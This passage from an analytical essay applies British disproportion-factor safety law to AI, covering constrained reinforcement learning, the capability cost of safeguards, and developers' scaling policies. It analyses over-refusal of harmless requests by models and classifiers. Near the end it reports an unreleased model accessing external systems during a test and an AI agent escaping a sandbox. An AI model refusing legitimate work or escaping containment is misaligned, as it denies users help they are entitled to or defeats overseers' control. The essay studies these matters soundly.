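*Convex Optimization* (Boyd and Vandenberghe) proves this for problems with "strong duality", in which the right penalty on harm gives the same best result as the limit. Many problems lack this property. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) shows that a large class of constrained decision problems has it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves it for continuous states and actions, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy keeps harm strictly below the limit.

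The proof relies on mixing policies. Any two policies can be combined into a third whose reward and harm both lie the same chosen fraction of the way between those of the original two. If mixtures are allowed, each further unit of harm reduction lowers performance by at least as much as the previous unit.

To get from the multiplier to the legal test, suppose that policy π has the highest value of V − λH. Then for any other policy π′,

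V(π′) − λH(π′) ≤ V(π) − λH(π)

If π′ is safer than π, rearranging gives

(V(π) − V(π′)) ÷ (H(π) − H(π′)) ≥ λ

So any further reduction in harm would lose at least λ units of performance per unit of harm. If π′ is more harmful, the same algebra shows that moving from π′ to π lost at most λ per unit. A duty holder with a disproportion factor behaves in the same way, adopting measures whose ratio of cost to benefit is below the factor and refusing those above it. If a point of reward is worth v pounds and a point of harm h pounds, then

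disproportion factor = λ × v ÷ h

Slack limits how much performance can be lost, so the multiplier is the harm removed per unit of performance lost. The disproportion factor is calculated from one divided by that multiplier.

Lee (2026) warns in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that the multiplier is a price for small changes. For larger cuts in harm, it gives only the minimum loss. Suppose the robot company meets a limit of 50 by running B (slow at crossings) on two days out of three and C (walking pace near people) on the third. The multiplier is 2.67, so tightening the limit to 10 should cost at least £107,000 a year. The actual loss is £213,000, because the later reductions are more expensive.

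### The robots on one scale

The next table converts each tolerance into the others. The company runs one policy all year. Value and harm are in thousands of pounds, and each ratio compares neighbouring policies.

| Implied disproportion factor | Policy | Slack that selects it | Cost limit that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | A: full speed | Below 2% | 100 or more |
| 0.5 to 2.67 | B: slow at crossings | 2% to just under 10% | 60 to just under 100 |
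| 2.67 to 8 | C: walking pace near people | 10% to just under 26% | 30 to just under 60 |
| 8 to 74 | D: quiet hours only | 26% to just under 100% | 10 to just under 30 |
| Above 74 | E: switched off | 100% | Below 10 |

A slack of 5% therefore implies a factor between 0.5 and 2.67, while a slack of 10% or a cost limit of 50 implies one between 2.67 and 8. These are ranges because the company has only five policies to choose from. With a slack of 10%, it accepts the step to C at a ratio of 2.67 and refuses the step to D at a ratio of 8, and any factor in between would lead to the same choice. This choice satisfies a factor of 3 but not a factor of 10.

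Stopping at C satisfies a factor of 3 only if the regulator compares each policy with the one before it. If the regulator uses A as the baseline instead, stopping at C implies a factor between 1.43 and 2.89.

The implied factor also falls if the regulator counts only the company's own losses, as British regulators do. If the company keeps a quarter of the task value, stopping at C implies a factor between 0.67 and 2. An engineer who counted total task value could think she had gone well beyond plain proportionality when, by the British method, she might not have reached it.

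### One slack, very different prices

A second system has to run every day, and its only safer policy reduces task value from £1,000,000 to £900,000 and expected harm from £100,000 to £95,000. With a slack of 10%, the system uses the safer policy, which gives up £100,000 of task value to avoid £5,000 of harm, a ratio of 20.

A company that owned both systems and allowed each a slack of 10% would pay £20 to prevent £1 of harm in the second system, but refuse to pay £8 to prevent £1 of harm from the robots. If it left the second system unchanged and ran the robots under D on five days out of eight and C on the rest, it would still give up £100,000, but would prevent £12,500 of harm instead of £5,000.

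A common cost limit has a similar effect. A limit of 95 makes the robots follow B, at a factor between 0.5 and 2.67, while the second system can meet it only at a factor of at least 20. To prevent the most harm for a given total loss, the company should use the same factor for both systems and let the slacks and limits differ. Although a common factor gives a pound's worth of harm the same weight wherever it falls, it doesn't give everyone the same level of safety, and people affected by the second system could object that they get no extra protection.

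Experiments also show that the same tolerance can imply very different weights on harm. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, adjust a trained system while it is running by making actions with high predicted harm less likely. A multiplier controls the strength of this adjustment. In each of five simulated environments, they set the multiplier's maximum so that the system keeps at least 75% of the reward it earns without the adjustment, which resembles a slack of 25%. The maximum was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

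Those figures are not disproportion factors, because Kwon and colleagues scale harm differently in each environment and their multiplier applies only to the predicted harm of the next step. Still, the same limit on lost performance allowed penalties of very different strengths.

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) provide data that come closer to showing how much reward is lost per unit of harm removed. They trained robots on eight simulated tasks with 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10, repeating each setting ten times, and plotted reward against harm. The slope of each curve gives this rate. They found that the multiplier needed to meet a given limit was "highly task-dependent".

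They also trained robots under limits of 10 and 25 with an automatically adjusted multiplier. Dividing the difference in reward by the difference in harm gives an approximate price for each task:

| Task | Reward at a limit of 25 | Reward at a limit of 10 | Reward lost per unit of harm removed | Share of reward lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reach goals | 22.83 | 6.62 | 0.98 | 71% |
| Press buttons | 5.59 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 92% |
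| Move in a circle | 41.80 | 42.43 | About 0 | None |

Results varied a lot between training runs, so these estimates of lost reward are rough. But the same tightening of the limit removed most of the reward on two tasks and none on the third. A designer who uses a limit of 10 for all three is therefore giving up very different amounts of reward on each without having chosen those amounts.

### Harm scores without a price

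Avoiding a collision appears to reduce reward by more points in the goal task than in the button task, yet tightening the limit took away a larger share of the reward for pressing buttons. The rankings differ because a point of reward means something different in each task. To compare these losses, someone would have to say what a goal, a button press and a collision are worth.

Suppose a point of reward in the goal task is worth £2 and a unit of harm is worth 50p. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 then has a cost-to-benefit ratio of about 3.9, and a duty holder with a disproportion factor of 3 may refuse it. If a unit of harm is worth £5 instead, the same simulation gives a ratio of about 0.4, and even plain proportionality requires the tighter limit.

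Most benchmarks supply neither value. *CRAX* counts a policy as safe if its harm score stays below 25 in an episode, but it doesn't give a point of harm a money value. A designer who adopts that limit therefore implies a rate for trading capability against harm points, but not a disproportion factor.

The conversion is easier where the limited resource already has a price. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes a system that answers questions by searching a network of facts, with limits on search steps and on tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes. It interprets the multiplier on tokens as the accuracy gained by allowing one more token. Developers know what a token costs, but they have no comparable price for an injury or the misuse of a chatbot.

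*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) brings machine learning closer to the legal calculation. It defines model risk as the expected consequence of incorrect or otherwise unhelpful outputs, and includes the cost of a failure in its analysis. Engineers may be able to estimate that cost when a model advises them on a structure, but a general-purpose chatbot has too many uses for a single estimate.

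Even with agreed values, the multiplier λ in a training log may not be the rate at which the designer traded reward for less harm. Spoor and colleagues rescaled the harm signal during training so that reward and harm had equal influence on the policy when λ was 1. If β is the scaling factor, the effective weight on harm is λ × β, and β can change during training. A logged multiplier of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the designer gave up one point of reward to avoid one point of harm.

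Errors in the estimate of harm affect the factor just as directly. If the robots' true harm is ten times the company's figure, the company's choice of C implies a factor between 0.27 and 0.8 instead of 2.67 to 8. Because that factor is below 1, an allowance for safety that seemed generous would fall short of an ordinary cost-benefit test.

### When the multiplier misleads

Some choices, such as policy F (task value 930, expected harm 50), have no implied factor, because a slack can select them but no weight on harm can. A company that stops at F has paid £5 for each £1 of harm avoided in moving from B, but refused to pay £1.50 for each £1 avoided in moving on to C. No single factor justifies both decisions.

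Mixing B and C would remove the problem, since running C on three days out of eight and B on the other five gives a value of 950 and harm of about 49, better than F on both measures. But a company may be unable to alternate, for example when a manufacturer has to choose one type of brake.

When a system's harm is below the limit, the limit's multiplier is zero. Under a harm limit of 50, a company that runs one policy all year chooses C, whose harm is 30. Raising the limit to 51 changes nothing, so the multiplier is zero, even though the company gave up £80,000 by moving from B to C. The range of 2.67 to 8 comes from comparing C with its neighbours, not from the slope at 50.

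At the other extreme, the multiplier grows without bound if no policy can meet the limit. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, classifies a situation as safe if the multiplier is zero, on the boundary if it is between zero and a preset threshold, and unsafe if it is above the threshold.

Learned multipliers also oscillate. In the earlier training example, the robots' λ stayed near its true value of 2.67 with an adjustment rate of 0.02. At a rate of 0.1, it would cycle through 1, 2 and 3, so the reported factor would depend on when training stopped. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still found oscillation and frequent safety violations in existing methods, including one designed to steady the multiplier. The paper's own method reduced violations by up to 74%.

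Knowing the right multiplier may not be enough to find the right policy either. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. The paper shows that no fixed set of weights makes the agent learn to do this. The robots have a simpler version of the problem. At a multiplier of 2.67, B and C score equally, so the company can't use the multiplier to work out that it should run B on exactly two days out of three.

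Strong duality can fail too. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer is unsure how the environment behaves and wants a policy that works in the worst case. The best penalised result then differs from the best result within the limit. This gap disappears if the designer knows how the environment behaves. Paternain and colleagues found another gap when a system can represent only crude policies, but proved that it shrinks as the system can represent finer ones.

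A single multiplier also limits only average harm. If the company wants a separate limit at every crossing, it needs a multiplier for each situation, and the implied factor may be 2 on one street and 20 on another. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies methods that estimate these multipliers with a neural network, which is used because continuous environments contain too many situations to store a separate multiplier for each.

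A designer can avoid several of these problems by measuring the finished policies instead of reading the multiplier. She needs the ratio for the last reduction in harm she accepted and the ratio for the next one she refused. Neither ratio depends on how the algorithm scaled or adjusted λ, and an outsider can check both. If the accepted ratio is higher than the refused one, as with F, then no disproportion factor supports her choice.

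### Starting from a declared factor

A designer can also start with a factor and derive the limit. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) and *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which fine-tunes language models, use a related technique. The designer sets a penalty for relaxing a limit, and the algorithm relaxes it until the next small relaxation would improve performance only as much as it adds to the penalty.

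Suppose the robot company starts from D and declares that each extra £1 of harm costs £3. Moving back to C gains £8 of task value for each extra £1 of harm, so the company relaxes the limit. Moving on to B would gain only £2.67 per £1, so it stops at C, as it would under a disproportion factor of 3. The same declaration would rule out the safer policy in the second system, because its ratio is 20.

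The declared cost doesn't have to be constant. *Every Sample Counts* considers a quadratic cost, under which each further relaxation adds more cost than the one before. A company could use this to apply a low factor when harm is slight and a higher one as harm grows, much as HSE's old guidance raised the factor with the risk. Someone would still have to set the costs that the algorithm uses to find the limit.

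## How much capability current safeguards cost

To apply a disproportion factor to a language model, a developer has to know how much each safeguard reduces the model's performance. The loss can take four forms, which affect different people.

| Kind of loss | Example | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower scores | A model solves fewer maths problems after safety training | All its users |
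| Refused legitimate requests | A filter mistakes a nurse's question for a poisoner's | Users whose work resembles misuse |
| Delay and computing cost | A second model checks every answer, or a release waits for better filters | The developer, and customers through higher prices and waiting |
| Withheld features | A company blocks all help with breaking into networks, even to test them | Professionals who need the feature, and the people they serve |

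### Lower reasoning scores after safety training

Much of the recent research concerns reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy and harmfulness of three open reasoning models. They trained each model separately on two sets of 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies, going through each set five times. One set, DirectRefusal, taught the models to refuse after a short, fixed thought. The other, taken from the SafeChain dataset, contained long chains of reasoning.

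Before safety training, the model s1.1-32B averaged 63.4% on three maths and science tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of 1,000 harmful questions. Training with SafeChain lowered its average score to 56.3% and its rate of harmful answers to 30.8%, while training with DirectRefusal lowered them to 32.5% and 0.8%.

SafeChain therefore lost 0.24 points of accuracy for each point it took off the harmful share, and DirectRefusal lost 0.52. Going from SafeChain to DirectRefusal lost 0.79 points of accuracy per point, so the later reductions in harm took more capability than the earlier ones, as they did for the delivery robots. A simpler option was to go back to the ordinary model that became s1.1-32B through reasoning training, which scored 40.8% and gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time. That would also lose 0.52 points of accuracy for each point of harm removed, the same as DirectRefusal.

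The rates differed between models. The next table uses GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, which all three models took.

| Model | Safety data | Accuracy lost (points) | Harmful answers removed (points) | Accuracy lost per point of harm removed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 7.1 | 29.6 | 0.24 |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 23.2 | 59.6 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek32B | SafeChain | 1.0 | 8.6 | 0.12 |
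| DeepSeek32B | DirectRefusal | 15.2 | 44.4 | 0.34 |
| LIMO32B | SafeChain | 8.1 | −1.0 | None removed |
| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | 14.6 | 28.3 | 0.52 |

SafeChain made LIMO32B less accurate and slightly more harmful, so no disproportion factor could justify using it on that model. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek32B lost little accuracy because the SafeChain examples, which a related DeepSeek model had produced, were similar to its own reasoning.

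These rates compare percentages, and a disproportion factor would also need a value for each side. A single value for all harmful answers would be hard to defend, because one of the questions in *Safety Tax* only asks for a Spanish swear word.

The SafeChain paper reported that its data could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found that reasoning got worse on all three of theirs. *Beyond SFT* (2025) partly supports Huang's result. It tried SafeChain and two other safety datasets on four reasoning tests and found that training on example answers can damage reasoning, depending on the quality of the examples.

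Researchers have since looked for ways to keep the safety gains while losing less reasoning ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including using better examples and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model writes its own safety examples. Compared with a standard form of reinforcement learning, this method made a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, safer, with similar reasoning ability and much less training time. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that its method had "a minimal impact" on mathematical reasoning and made models safer than the strongest competing method did.

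Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. About a year later, other researchers nearly avoided it on some tests. Nobody has measured the improvement on the same models, though, and Qwen3-0.6B has about a fiftieth as many parameters as s1.1-32B. In September 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reported a slight loss even with methods designed to prevent it. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), from November, describes a further attempt to remove the loss, by choosing training examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding answers that a program can check.

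Lower scores affect every user, but perhaps not equally. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) tests whether the loss depends on the user's language by comparing four open models with copies that no longer have their refusal training.

### The cost of screening conversations

A developer can instead leave the main model unchanged and add a classifier, a smaller AI model that checks conversations and blocks harmful ones. The classifier uses computing power and blocks some harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed such a system in 2025 to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

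Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2025 system cut the success rate of attempts to bypass Claude's safety training from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system increased computing use by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase Anthropic noted was not statistically significant.

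The number of wrongful refusals per attack stopped depends on how common attacks are. In a million conversations, the classifiers would wrongly refuse about 3,800. If 1,000 of the million were attacks like those in the test, the classifiers would stop about 816, or one for every 4.7 wrongful refusals. If only ten were attacks, they would stop about eight, or one for roughly every 470 wrongful refusals.

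Stopping one attack may be worth even 470 wrongful refusals. If each refusal costs a user £1 and one attack in a thousand would lead to a death, stopping an attack is worth £2,264 at HSE's value for a fatality, almost five times the £470 cost of the refusals. The extra computing would add to that cost, and nobody knows what share of attacks would actually lead to a death.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2025 design with three newer ones. It counted a serious failure whenever an attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

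| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious failures per million attempts | Refusals per 100,000 real requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate checks on requests and answers (2025 design) | 100 | 18.7 | 73 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 38 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 36 |
| A probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 50 |

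The last system is cheap to run because its probe reuses calculations the main model has already made. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a full classifier. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model.

It does better than the 2025 design in all three columns, so a developer that kept the old design would lose performance and gain nothing. The choice between the last two systems is less clear. The final one needs an eighth of the computing power of the previous one but refuses 14 more requests in every 100,000. It may also be safer. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, when they would have expected one or two at the previous system's rate, but that difference could be due to chance.

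Computing costs have fallen much further than refusals. Anthropic says the refusal rate for harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure comes from the earlier sample of 5,000 conversations. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

Even without a classifier, safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent thousands of harmless prompts to six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of safe questions that look dangerous, and between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a similar set.

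A company that promised to refuse no more than 5% of harmless requests would therefore pass one test and fail the other. Both sets contain only prompts chosen to provoke mistakes, so neither rate applies to ordinary use. The rates also don't measure how much harm the same caution prevented, so they can't show whether the refusals were disproportionate to that harm.

Users bear most of this loss, but the company bears some of it too. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched records of real conversations with 15 models for near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes answered and sometimes refused. For about half of the models with precise results, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue using the model. The other half showed no clear effect.

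Under the British approach, the company could count this lost business as a sacrifice. If users keep coming back after a refusal, the company has little commercial reason to make its filter more accurate.

Over-refusal hasn't fallen steadily from one model to the next. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. When Claude Opus 4.7 came out, SC Media reported complaints that its filter was blocking ordinary software work, computational biology and security teaching materials.

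### The same model with and without safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone, but classifiers blocked many requests about cybersecurity and biology and usually passed them to a weaker Claude model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations.

Outside testers couldn't obtain Mythos 5, so they measured what Fable's users received. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, describes tests by Vals AI. Fable scored 75.14% on a broad index of useful tasks when the weaker model answered blocked requests. Counting those requests as failures lowered the score slightly, to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the same change lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%.

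An average can therefore hide a large loss to a few users. A 1% slack on the broad index would easily allow these refusals, even though a scientist could lose more than a third of the correct answers. A developer that wanted to protect such users would need a separate limit for each field.

The next release allowed a direct comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 confirms that they are the same model with different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), reports that in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. This gap is a clear measure of lost capability, but it can't be used in a disproportion test without a matching figure for the attacks prevented.

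The loss also depends on which model is used for comparison. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi argues that ordinary users should compare Fable with Opus 4.8, the model they would otherwise have, because Anthropic was never going to give them Mythos. He estimates that the safeguards interrupt about 5% of requests. An Anthropic manager told Fortune (2026) that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 and other leading models. If the blocked requests were typical, an average user would lose 0.5 to 1 point compared with an unrestricted model but gain 9.5 to 19 points over Opus. A biologist whose requests all went to Opus would gain nothing.

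Anthropic chose those refusals partly to avoid a delay. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology requests at launch. Waiting for more accurate classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The decision limited the loss to users with biology questions, whereas a delay would have affected all prospective users.

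By August, a retrained classifier had cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early tests of Fable 5.2 in November showed a further fall of about 40% compared with Fable 5.1. Blocks on cybersecurity requests fell by about 60%. If Fable 5.1 kept the August biology settings, Fable 5.2 would block only about 9 of every 100 biology requests that were blocked at launch. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, better classifiers could have avoided most of the original refusals.

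Refusals can also increase when a developer adds a safeguard. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a classifier that the company added in June, after researchers at Amazon reported a gap in the safeguards and the US government restricted the model. The classifier closed the gap in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had found that weaker models on the market could already do what the Amazon researchers described, so the classifier may have prevented very little harm.

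Some losses are deliberate rather than the result of classifier mistakes. Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from helping with penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The company acknowledged that such tasks are part of security professionals' daily work, but said it would block them until it could limit access to people it trusted. In August, Fable was still unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic says another safeguard passes requests for help developing advanced AI models to an Opus model.

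Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial work in security or biomedicine to apply for Mythos. Those that Anthropic accepts lose only the time and effort of applying. Everyone else still bears the loss of capability, including patients who might have benefited from a rejected applicant's research.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

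A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous things. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a way to remove documents related to biological threats from training data. Documents that contain prohibited terms go to a classifier, which checks them to avoid discarding harmless biology. The aim is for the model to know much less about biological threats but roughly as much about everything else.

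Bengio and colleagues consider this kind of filtering effective, especially for broad fields of knowledge rather than narrow behaviours. But filtering a large dataset is expensive, and mistakes can make the remaining data worse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that harmful passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, so deleting whole documents removes too much. It proposes filtering individual tokens instead.

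Filtering training data doesn't require a check on every conversation, and it can make a model safer even when anyone can download and modify it. However, it removes the knowledge for everyone. Anthropic can relax a classifier for a virologist it has vetted, but a developer that had filtered out virology would have to train the model further or offer her a different one.

### What falling costs mean for a fixed tolerance

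Suppose a developer spends £200 million a year on computing for a chatbot, and a classifier would prevent £10 million of harm a year. If the classifier adds 23.7% to the computing bill, as Anthropic's did in 2025, it costs £47.4 million. That is 4.7 times the harm prevented, so a developer with a disproportion factor of 3 could refuse it. If the classifier adds 1%, it costs £2 million, or 0.2 times the harm prevented, and the developer would have to use it even under plain proportionality.

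The decision changed even though the factor stayed the same, so a developer that rejected a safeguard based on last year's figures would have to repeat the calculation when a better method appeared.

Other tolerances have different effects when safeguards need less computing. If a rule only limits the remaining harm, and the old classifier already met the limit, the developer can switch to the new classifier and keep the entire saving. With a slack of 25% on computing, the developer would instead have to use up to another 24% to reduce harm further. A slack of 5% would have ruled out the old classifier in 2025 and allowed the new one in 2026.

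The capability lost to safeguards can rise again as models improve. Because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin, which means blocking more requests that are probably harmless. A fixed limit on refusals would have prevented this, even if the additional harm avoided far outweighed the help users lost. Anthropic could justify the wider margin with a disproportion factor, but it would need to estimate the harm avoided as well as count the refusals.

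## Who should set the tolerance

When Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin, it decided for its users how many harmless requests the model would refuse. AI companies mostly set their own tolerances. A regulator, an elected government, the users or the people exposed to the harm could set them instead.

Under British safety law, the duty holder proposes what to do and must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The regulator can challenge the proposal, and if they still disagree, a court decides. The 2025 nuclear review called for the government to have more say in what is tolerable.

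| Who decides | What they know best | Reason to be too lax | Reason to be too strict | Who can correct them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What each safeguard does to the system | Refusals and delays lose customers | A scandal may cost it more than the harm costs the victims | Regulators, courts and customers |
| Regulator | How several companies handle the same risk | It relies on the industry for information | It gets blamed for accidents, but rarely for lost benefits | Ministers and courts |
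| Elected government | What else the country needs | Fear of falling behind other countries | Public alarm after an accident | Voters and courts |
| Users | What a refusal costs them | Other people may bear the harm | Little, if they can change the setting | The developer, by restricting the settings |
| People exposed to the harm | What an injury would mean to them | Little, unless they also use the system | They may get none of the benefit | Whoever is obliged to consult them |

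### How incentives change the choice

A disproportion factor can express these incentives in a single number. Suppose someone in the robot example considers only their own share of the benefits and harms. They will choose the same policy as an impartial judge who uses a factor of

share of the harm they bear ÷ share of the task value they keep

The shares in the next table are invented. The weight a regulator gives to the benefit or the harm has the same effect as a share, even though the regulator neither keeps the benefit nor bears the harm.

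| Who decides | Weight on task value | Weight on harm | Implied factor | Policy chosen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Company that pays for a tenth of the harm | 25% | 10% | 0.4 | A: full speed |
| Company that pays for all the harm | 25% | 100% | 4 | C: walking pace near people |
| Customers the robots never endanger | 75% | 0% | 0 | A: full speed |
| Residents who order nothing | 0% | 90% | No upper limit | E: switched off |
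| Regulator that largely ignores lost benefits | 10% | 100% | 10 | D: quiet hours only |
| Government that counts everyone equally | 100% | 100% | 1 | B: slow at crossings |

The company's choice depends on how much of the harm it pays for. A company that pays for all of it is stricter than plain proportionality requires, because most of the benefit it gives up would have gone to customers. Making companies compensate victims can therefore correct a lax tolerance without anyone setting a number. But the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to trace it to a particular model, and no AI company could pay for a catastrophe. At HSE's value per death, a million deaths would come to about £2.3 trillion.

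Regulators may err in the other direction. If inspectors get blamed for every injury but not for undelivered parcels, they have reason to act as if the factor were 10 even when the law sets a lower one. ONR's rules can have a similar effect, because its inspectors don't count benefits that a duty holder's customers lose.

Competition can make a company tolerate more harm than it would based on its share of the harm alone. Suppose the robot company keeps a quarter of the task value and pays for a quarter of the harm. It earns £225,000 a year under A and £230,000 under B, so it prefers B, where its robots slow down at crossings. But if a tenth of its customers would then leave for a faster rival, it would earn only £207,000 under B and would keep its robots at full speed. If its rivals had to slow down too, the customers would have no reason to leave, and the company would prefer B again.

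### What the developers' own policies require

Anthropic has used this argument to weaken a promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

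Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. In it, the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledges that this had not yet happened. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers do not.

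Anthropic has replaced the old limit with a risk report, published every three to six months, in which it must explain whether it believes a model's benefits justify its risks. The policy contains no disproportion factor and no maximum probability of catastrophe. Comparing total benefits with total risks is also a weak test. The robots would pass it at full speed because their task value is ten times their expected harm, even though slowing down at crossings would prevent harm worth twice the task value lost.

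Other parts of the policy are stricter. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. It also promises to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a release. This second commitment resembles the British expectation that duty holders follow good practice.

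Anthropic promises to delay its most advanced models in two situations. The promises cover only models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In other situations, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

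The two promises do not cover cases where a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when competition is most likely to make a company careless. Anthropic may then argue that its own model adds little to the danger from everyone else's. Koessler and her co-authors warned that every company could excuse recklessness this way. Anthropic must still describe the total risk candidly, compare its safeguards with its competitors' and report what it has done to warn the public.

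The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision. If the argument about competitors plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve, but the people exposed to the risk have no vote in either case.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that its fundamental design principle is flexibility. A fixed promise has the advantage that outsiders can tell when a company breaks it. Anthropic can answer that a promise it expected to abandon under pressure would have given false reassurance. But it gave up this one before that pressure came, so nobody knows whether it would have kept the promise.

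OpenAI also leaves the decision to its executives. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, they can approve or reject recommendations about safeguards, with oversight from a board committee. In its April 2025 update to the framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

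The conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. Small adjustments can also add up if several companies have similar clauses, because each time one company relaxes its requirements, the others may have grounds to do the same. Google DeepMind similarly says in its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* that whether it adopts its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

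### When companies hold a model back

OpenAI has nevertheless accepted some large losses of capability. It paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cybersecurity test (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). The company was also preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it. The company said it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

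That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

These decisions show that competition doesn't always prevent a company from being cautious. They reveal less about how much OpenAI would give up to protect people other than its customers, because a model that doesn't behave as intended is also a worse product, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to withhold it. The delay was also fairly short and ended when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A harder test would be a model that customers liked but that endangered other people.

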